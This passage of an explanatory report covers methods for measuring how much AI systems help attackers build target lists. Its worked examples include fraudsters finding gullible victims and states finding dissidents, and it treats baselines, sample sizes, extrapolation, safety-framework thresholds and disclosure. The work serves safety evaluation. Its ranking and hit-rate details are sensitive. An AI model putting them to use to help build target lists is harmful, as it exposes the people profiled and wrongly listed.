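Results for a single budget and base rate can be misleading, so she should report a range. The table shows the two-bell-curve model's predictions for a million people, with m = 1 for the AI system and m = 0.5 for the baseline. Each cell lists the AI system's result first, then the baseline's.

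| People sought in the population | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.8 and 0.5 | 9 and 3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 and 0.6 | 18 and 5 | 92 and 34 |
| 10,000 | 26 and 6 | 162 and 46 | 874 and 332 |

When an attacker is looking for 1,000 people, the uplift ratio falls from 5 to 2.7 as the list grows from 100 names to 10,000, while targeting uplift rises from about three people to 58. The AI system would therefore look most dangerous in the hands of a small attacker if the evaluator reported only the ratio, and in the hands of a large one if she reported only targeting uplift. Both are true in a sense, so she should report both measures.

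### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator compares the fraudster's AI system, which finds 20 victims in 1,000 calls, with five other ways of choosing whom to call.

| Baseline | Victims found | Targeting uplift | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dialling | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Oldest customers first | 5 | 15 | 4 |
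| A human analyst who reads 2,000 files | 8 | 12 | 2.5 |
| An earlier AI model, free to download | 18 | 2 | 1.1 |
| A statistical model trained on the bank's fraud records | 22 | −2 | 0.9 |

The system looks alarming when compared with random dialling but useless when compared with the statistical model. The statistical model would be the right baseline for a dishonest bank employee, but the fraudster could not have trained it because he doesn't have the bank's fraud records. If he can download the earlier AI model, his right baseline is 18 victims and the new system's uplift is two.

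An evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor could miss a large cumulative change. If every release found 10% more victims than the last, eight releases would more than double the total without any single comparison looking serious. The evaluator should therefore also keep a fixed baseline that uses no AI, such as the oldest-first list, and report uplift against both the previous model and this baseline.

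A fraudster with access to an AI system would also use the birth dates he already has. If age and the AI system's score are independent and the two-bell-curve model holds, a ranking that uses both would find about 24 victims, and the uplift over age alone would be 19 instead of 15. The fair comparison is between the best list he can make with the AI system and the best he can make without it.

The analyst in the table judges individuals more accurately than the AI system but can read only 2,000 of the 100,000 files. He chooses the oldest customers' files, which include eight or nine of the victims, and recognises almost all of those victims. A comparison of accuracy per person would favour him, but the AI system finds more than twice as many victims because it reads every file. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models were more accurate and more efficient than people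 at inferring traits from synthetic profiles. An evaluator would also have to give a human analyst the attacker's file and a realistic deadline to find out what he adds to a fraud.

A randomised trial can measure targeting uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one for non-experts planning attacks with weapons such as biological agents. On the first day, some participants have the model and the rest have the internet and a traditional search engine. Some of the second group return the next day to improve their plans with the model. In a targeting trial, comparing the two groups on the first day would show how much the model helps someone build a target list from nothing. Comparing the returning participants' lists before and after the second day would show how much the model improves an existing list. However, because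 nobody returns for a second day without the model, some of that improvement could come from the extra day of work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends monitoring what participants use, because those in the control group may use AI without permission, which makes uplift look smaller. It recommends fixing the model version because a developer may update the model halfway through the trial.

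Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, tested an algorithm on photographs of more than a million people. Given one liberal and one conservative, the algorithm identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire. Its accuracy was still 69% after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity, so these traits explain only a small part of its success.

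These percentages are equivalent to AUCs, so we can use the two-bell-curve model to estimate recall for a short list. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall would be about 1.2% for the algorithm, 0.6% for the questionnaire and 0.2% for the human judges. If the model holds that far up the ranking, the algorithm's lead of six percentage points over the questionnaire would mean twice as many correct names on the list.

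### How many people a test needs

Finding enough persons sought is likely to be the hardest part of the test. If a cutoff passes 0.1% of the population and, with the m = 1 score, 1.8% of persons sought, a group of 200 known persons sought would have about four above the cutoff. The 95% interval around four runs from roughly one to ten, so the enrichment could be anywhere from about 5 to 50. About one such test in 40 would have nobody above the cutoff, and the evaluator might conclude that the system can't do the task.

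She needs about 1,400 known persons sought (25 / 0.018) to expect 25 of them above the line. The interval for enrichment would then be about 12 to 26. Precision depends mainly on the number above the line, so she would need about 14,000 at a cutoff that passed only 0.18% of persons sought.

The random sample adds uncertainty too. If h known persons sought and q random people score above a cutoff that she fixed in advance, the standard error of the enrichment, as a share of its value, is about

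√(1/h + 1/q)

If 25 of the known persons sought score above the line, and about ten of 10,000 random people do, the error is 37%. With 100,000 random people, it falls to 22%. Random people need no labels, so she may be able to score many more of them for little money, though she still needs a lawful basis for using their data.

Stopping rules from privacy research may not suit this task. Francis and Wagner keep testing until the 95% interval for precision is at most ten percentage points wide. That is sensible for an attack that is right 90% of the time, but the fraudster's list has a precision of only 2%. An interval that wide could include both the precision of random dialling and a precision five times that of his list.

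Jälkö and colleagues show that estimates at low false positive rates can be unreliable even with far more computing power. To correct the inflated recall that comes from pooling, they rescaled each record's scores based on its scores when it is not in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, estimates from 64 shadow models then came close to reference estimates from 4,096. They consider it computationally infeasible to search for the single most vulnerable record with this measure.

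The warning about drawing repeatedly from one limited pool also applies to volunteers. If an evaluator estimates her margin of error by testing random halves of the same 1,400 people, the variance between the halves is only about half what it would be with new volunteers each time.

Comparing a system with a strong baseline takes many more people. Suppose the AI system puts 1.8% of persons sought above the line and the baseline puts 1.4% there. With 1,400 known persons sought, she would expect about 25 above the line with the system and 20 with the baseline, and the test would usually show no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 16,000 known persons sought if the two methods rarely found the same people. At the 0.5% level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*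 sets for new causal claims, she would need about 27,000. A small study that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and its report should give the largest uplift consistent with the data.

### Extrapolating to a shorter list

An evaluator who can identify only 200 of the people sought might measure recall at a looser cutoff, where more of them pass, and use the result to estimate recall at the top of the list. In AI safety, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to rare outputs, using tests on a few hundred requests to predict how a model would behave across many thousands.

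They begin by estimating, for each test request, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses may have a small p. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten requests with the highest scores. For each, they plot the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high against the score itself. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions these points fall close to a straight line. Extending the line shows how high the riskiest request in 100,000 is likely to score, even if the test included only 1,000.

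Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts depend on just ten requests, and the researchers did not test them on later requests of a different kind.

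In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real requests that a public dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also show that the method can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. Their remedy is to train the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast, which doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a model as it is.

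Applying the method to rare people instead of rare outputs raises a further problem, because a high score for gullibility is only a guess about a person. In the work of Jones and colleagues, the score directly measures the risk, which is the chance of bad behaviour. Extending the line to a whole population would predict how high the top gullibility scores go, but not how many of the top scorers are victims. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of many unseen requests exceeds a danger level, and it has the same limitation when applied to targeting. An evaluator would have to fit the line to people already known to be the kind sought, and use the random sample to set the cutoff.

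The straight line may also be the wrong shape. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it doesn't hold for bell curves, where its forecasts tend to be too high. Suppose she uses the m = 1 score, measures recall at two cutoffs, which 20% and 5% of the persons sought pass, and draws a line through those points. At the cutoff for the top 0.1% of the population, the line predicts a recall of 2.3%, but the true figure is 1.8%. For the top 0.01%, it predicts 0.8%, but the true figure is 0.3%.

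A rare, conspicuous group can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose one in 200 persons sought writes so openly that the system scores them far above everyone else. In the million-person example, about five of them would be in the top 1,000, as many persons sought as the m = 0.5 score places there in total. A sample of 200 known persons sought has a 37% chance of including none of this group, and a line fitted to the others' scores would not reveal that the group exists.

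Extrapolating a short distance, such as from a recall of 5% to one near 2%, seems reasonable as a rough guide. The report should keep the projected figure separate from the count and should not use a low projection as evidence that a system is safe.

### Volunteers, memorised data and caution

The people available for a test are often easier to draw inferences about than the people an attacker wants to target. Lermen and colleagues note that someone who publicly links two accounts may never have cared about anonymity. Splitting one person's posts into two profiles avoids that problem, but people may behave differently on an account they want to keep secret.

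An evaluator can partly correct for this by reporting results separately for people who reveal different amounts. In the Reddit film test, suppose half the sample were people whose two profiles share one film and half were people whose profiles share ten or more. The estimated recall at 90% precision would be about 26%, three times the figure for everyone in the test. If the evaluator knows how common each group is in the real population, she can reweight the results to match. Reweighting can't correct for differences she hasn't measured, such as how carefully people hide.

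The model's training data may also contain the answers. Lermen and colleagues suspect most training sets include Reddit and Hacker News but not LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memorisation can't explain all of their results, because the system did better when it reasoned for longer. An evaluator can test for memorisation with posts written after the model's training ended, provided the posts from the known people sought and those from the random sample both date from that period. Otherwise, the system may tell the two groups apart by date.

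Whether the evaluator should remove the effect of memorisation depends on whether the posts of the attacker's targets are also in the training data. If they are, the model's memory helps the attacker, and a test without it would understate the danger. Otherwise, the advantage from memory is an artefact of the test.

People who know they are at risk may change what they write. *Beyond PII* examined whether participants could rewrite text to prevent a model from inferring their traits. An evaluator could add a similar condition by asking some volunteers to edit their posts as if a hostile reader were looking for them. Suppose half of the 1,000 people sought hid every clue and scored like the general population. The m = 1 system would then find about ten of the people sought in its top 1,000, instead of 18. Nearly all ten would be people who had hidden nothing, and they would be as exposed as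 before.

### Reporting the result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It was written for chemical and biological benchmarks, but much of it also applies to tests of targeting. Reports that follow it include the threat model, an example question and answer, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the number of runs. They also state what results would have changed the conclusion and whether the testers wrote that down beforehand. For targeting, this means setting the acceptable level of uplift before anyone has seen the results.

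A targeting report also needs the attacker's description, the source of the known persons sought, the result of the blind ranking and the number of refusals. For each list budget, it should include the counts for the AI system and every baseline, with intervals, and the number of people that the system and each baseline both found.

Some of these details, especially the best scoring method and its hit rate, would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public version, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body alongside the results.

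## Setting thresholds and counting the harm of wrong picks

Once an evaluator has measured targeting uplift, the company that built the AI system has to decide how much is acceptable. Large AI companies set capability thresholds for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but none of the main frameworks has one for finding people.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each list the dangers for which the company has set thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, lists risks that every signatory must assess. Artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces its text.

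| Framework | Dangers it names |
|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
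| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

None of these entries covers inferring people's traits, unmasking pseudonymous accounts or surveillance. Anthropic tests whether its models can link accounts and sort protesters into categories, but its policy sets no threshold for the results. OpenAI's list may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

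Smaller developers' policies have the same gap. In METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, the closest entries are NVIDIA's "unlawful discrimination at-scale" and Cohere's concern about outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Both cover unfair treatment of people rather than the ability to find them.

The EU code comes closest, because its definition of harmful manipulation mentions "personalised targeting". But the definition is about distorting what people believe or do, so it might cover a fraudster who uses a list to deceive people on a large scale, though probably not a police force that uses one to decide whom to question.

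CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft left privacy and discrimination off its list of selected risks. The final text mentions privacy only as an example for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess the four named risks and are also expected to identify others. If a company identified targeting as a further risk, the code would require it to define measurable risk tiers, which could be based on the number of extra people found.

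Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the harm at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.

Fraud would probably not meet the severity test. If each victim loses $20,000 and an AI system helps a fraudster find 15 extra victims, it adds $300,000 in losses. It would take more than 330,000 such fraudsters to cause even $100 billion in damage. Repression could meet the test if a state killed or gravely injured every opponent it found. If it were looking for 50,000 opponents among 50 million people, the m = 1 score would put about 4,600 of them in the top 500,000, compared with 500 by chance, so there would be thousands of extra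 victims.

### Usage rules and the surveillance dispute

Companies handle many other dangers through usage rules that restrict what customers may do. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. It instead bans political manipulation and investigates misuse. OpenAI (2026) later included harmful manipulation in a separate framework written to meet legal requirements. Anthropic similarly addresses concerns outside its scaling policy through its usage policy and its research on social impacts.

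A company can forbid harmful lists in its usage rules without measuring how good the lists are. But to enforce those rules it has to notice violations, and it can't if the attacker runs a stolen or downloaded model on his own computers. A threshold can prompt the company to add safeguards before it releases the model.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current AI is too unreliable for such weapons and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. He objected to surveillance because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale. More accurate AI would partly answer his objection to autonomous weapons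 but would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

The refusal covered only domestic surveillance, since Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Hegseth responded to the refusal by saying he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether such designations were lawful.

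The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that no extra restriction was needed because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* replies that the government doesn't count the data it buys as surveillance. It cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. With data like this, an analyst could choose a characteristic and ask a language model to find everyone who has it.

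Experts quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* disagreed about who should set the limits. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, but he criticised the lack of clear rules. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted neither the Pentagon nor a company to decide. Measuring uplift wouldn't settle who should decide, but it would give them a figure that doesn't depend on what counts as surveillance.

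### Three forms of threshold

A threshold for targeting could use the uplift ratio, the number of extra people found or the cost per person found. Existing frameworks have rough precedents for all three. Anthropic's policy uses a ratio in one test, which is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. OpenAI defines severe harm in absolute numbers. Anthropic also considers whether its models could replace its research staff at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

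The three forms can produce very different results for the same list. Suppose an attacker scores a million people at one cent each and checks the top 1,000 at $5 each. His list has an enrichment factor of 18, and the baseline is a random list of the same length.

| Base rate | Persons found | Uplift ratio | Extra persons found | Cost per person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 180 | 18 | 170 | $83 |
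| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 18 | 17 | $833 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 18 | 0.017 | $833,000 |

In the last row, there is only one person to find, and he has a 1.8% chance of being on the list. At that rate, an attacker would need about 56,000 checks for each person found, compared with 56 when the base rate is one in 1,000. A threshold based on the ratio would treat both lists as equally dangerous.

Ratios work better for AI research than for targeting because the baseline in AI research is large, so doubling it is a big change. In targeting, the baseline may be so close to zero that even an 18-fold increase is small in absolute terms. But a ratio is convenient for an early test because the evaluator can estimate enrichment without knowing the base rate. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A high enrichment factor could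 serve as a similar alert, after which the evaluator would estimate how many extra people a particular attacker would find.

That number is closer to the harm, so it makes sense to base the main threshold on it. But it depends on the attacker, and 15 extra victims may seem few for one fraudster but not when hundreds use the same system. A company therefore has to set the threshold for a particular attacker and estimate how many such attackers there are. It should also compare the threshold with the upper end of the evaluator's interval.

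Cost per person found helps show who could start using such a list. The fraudster pays $300 per victim with the AI system and $1,000 without it, so if a victim is worth $500 to him, the AI system makes the fraud profitable. The labour required once limited surveillance by states as well. Just Security describes a US Army programme during the Vietnam War that used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent. Scoring 100,000 people at one cent each would cost $1,000, although a score contains far less information than a file.

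Costs can fall without any improvement in the ranking. If scoring became ten times cheaper, the cost in the table's middle row would drop from $833 to $333, while the other two measures stayed the same. A company that used a cost threshold would have to recheck it whenever prices changed, even without releasing a new model.

The baseline matters for all three forms. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for known biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines prevent a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. But when Google decides whether to release a model, it may also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If the baseline included the free model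 that the fraudster could already download, his uplift would fall from 15 victims to two. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

### Counting the people wrongly listed

Most people on the list are not the ones the attacker was looking for, and targeting uplift does not count them. Even a much better ranking hardly reduces their number, as these figures from the million-person example show.

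| List of 1,000 people | Persons sought | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 999 |
| m = 1 | 18 | 982 |
| m = 2 | 129 | 871 |

When the people sought are rare, the number of wrong picks is close to the length of the list. AI therefore affects the number of wrong picks mainly by making longer lists affordable, or by persuading someone to act on a list at all. The fraudster's AI system wrongly lists 980 people, compared with 995 when he calls the oldest customers first. The system reduces wrong calls by 15 only if he would otherwise have made those baseline calls. If he would not have made them because they lose money, all 980 wrong calls are additional.

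How much this matters depends on what happens to the people listed:

total harm = h × harm to each person sought + (k − h) × harm to each person wrongly listed

If a list contains 18 people who are sought and 982 who are not, the wrong picks account for most of the harm when being wrongly listed is more than about one fifty-fifth as bad as being correctly listed. An unwanted phone call from a fraudster is far less than one fifty-fifth as bad as losing one's savings, so nearly all the harm from his list falls on the people he seeks. If a state takes everyone on its list in for questioning, the harm to each person may be about the same, in which case 98% of the total falls on people it was not looking for.

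The consequences can also last much longer than an interrogation. Just Security lists denial of immigration benefits, extra scrutiny at the border, a visit from the police and a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. It says officials may act on weak evidence because an analyst might reasonably expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one, and because people tend to trust a computer's output. Just Security also cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

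Lookalikes are more likely than other people to be wrongly picked. In the earlier calculation, with 5,000 lookalikes in a population of a million, a lookalike has about a one in ten chance of being in the top 1,000, compared with about one in 2,000 for everyone else who is not sought. If the lookalikes belong to one religion or ethnic group, that group will bear much of the harm, as naturalised citizens might when ICE searches ELITE for people with an immigration history. An evaluator should therefore report who is wrongly listed as well as how many.

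### Whether a better ranking is the wrong thing to fear

Some critics of prediction think accuracy is a poor guide to harm. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argued in 2021 that people have a right to what he calls predictive privacy. Someone violates it by predicting sensitive information about a person from other people's data, without the person's knowledge or against their will, and treating them differently as a result. This is a violation whether or not the prediction is right, because a correct one exposes something the person chose not to reveal, and a wrong one gets them treated as if it were true.

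In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to good decisions, that developers often predict what is easy to measure instead of what matters, and that many social outcomes are hard to predict. They think developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

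If these critics are right, evaluators who worry about better rankings may be worrying about the wrong thing. A state could arrest 1,000 people picked by a system that does no better than chance, and 999 of the arrests could be wrongful. The system would have zero targeting uplift, so it would pass any threshold based on uplift, even though its output had helped to justify those wrongful arrests.

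This is a good reason not to treat low uplift as proof that a system is harmless, but uplift still matters. Going from the m = 1 score to the m = 2 score would expose 111 more dissidents to a state that wanted to imprison them. Combining this harm with the harm to people wrongly listed in one figure could hide it. An evaluator who counted only errors would conclude that the better ranking was safer, because it wrongly lists 111 fewer people. The report should therefore give the number of extra people found and the number wrongly listed separately.

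Uplift and the number of wrong picks may also need different remedies. Uplift depends largely on what the model can do, so a developer can test for it before release. The number of wrong picks depends mostly on how many people somebody decides to act against, and usage rules, courts and the law are better placed to limit that number.

### The same ranking in aid and medicine

Ranking people by a weak score can also help them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no complete register of who was poor. In a 2022 *Nature* paper, Emily Aiken and colleagues used mobile phone records to estimate which subscribers were poorest. Their method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It left out 9% to 35% more than methods that relied on a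 complete register.

Someone wrongly picked for aid gains money, though possibly at the expense of someone poorer, and the people missed go without. An aid agency therefore cares a great deal about recall, as a health service does. Both can use the same score as an attacker. For example, a list of the people most likely to be depressed could be useful to a clinic or to someone looking for victims.

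This would be a strong objection to banning every model that ranks people well, but a threshold doesn't have to lead to a ban. OpenAI points out that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Anthropic filters dangerous requests about biological weapons but can exempt trusted users. A company could similarly let aid agencies and hospitals rank large populations while restricting other customers. That would be harder to enforce than a weapons filter, because most steps in building a target list look like ordinary summarising or sorting. The company might have to check who the customer is and how many people they are profiling. Even then, some useful projects would be delayed, and small organisations might struggle to prove they were trustworthy.

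### Publishing the hit rate

An evaluator who reports that a model finds 20 victims in 1,000 calls may also be advertising it to fraudsters. The risk is greatest when attackers don't yet know how well a method works and, as Herley showed, could badly overestimate their returns. A low figure might deter some of them, as could evidence that the model does no better than calling the oldest customers first.

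Existing frameworks allow companies to withhold dangerous details. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results for safety reasons, and the EU code lets companies remove material that would weaken their safeguards. Anthropic may omit information that people could exploit to cause harm, but it promises to disclose any removal and try to explain it. When it uses outside reviewers, they also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Its policy requires an outside review if it has removed a lot from a report on models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. A model could be very good at finding victims without crossing that threshold, and the review might then depend on the trust's request.

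Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a company says only that its model is safe, nobody outside can tell whether it compared the model with random dialling or with a competent fraudster. A bank that doesn't know which customers are easy to find can't warn them. The company could publish the type of attacker, the baseline and a broad range for the uplift, such as 10 to 100 extra victims per million people scored, and withhold the prompts and the exact hit rate. Governments and criminals already use these models to choose targets, so they know the idea is worth trying. They would gain much more from a working method than from a rough estimate of its performance.
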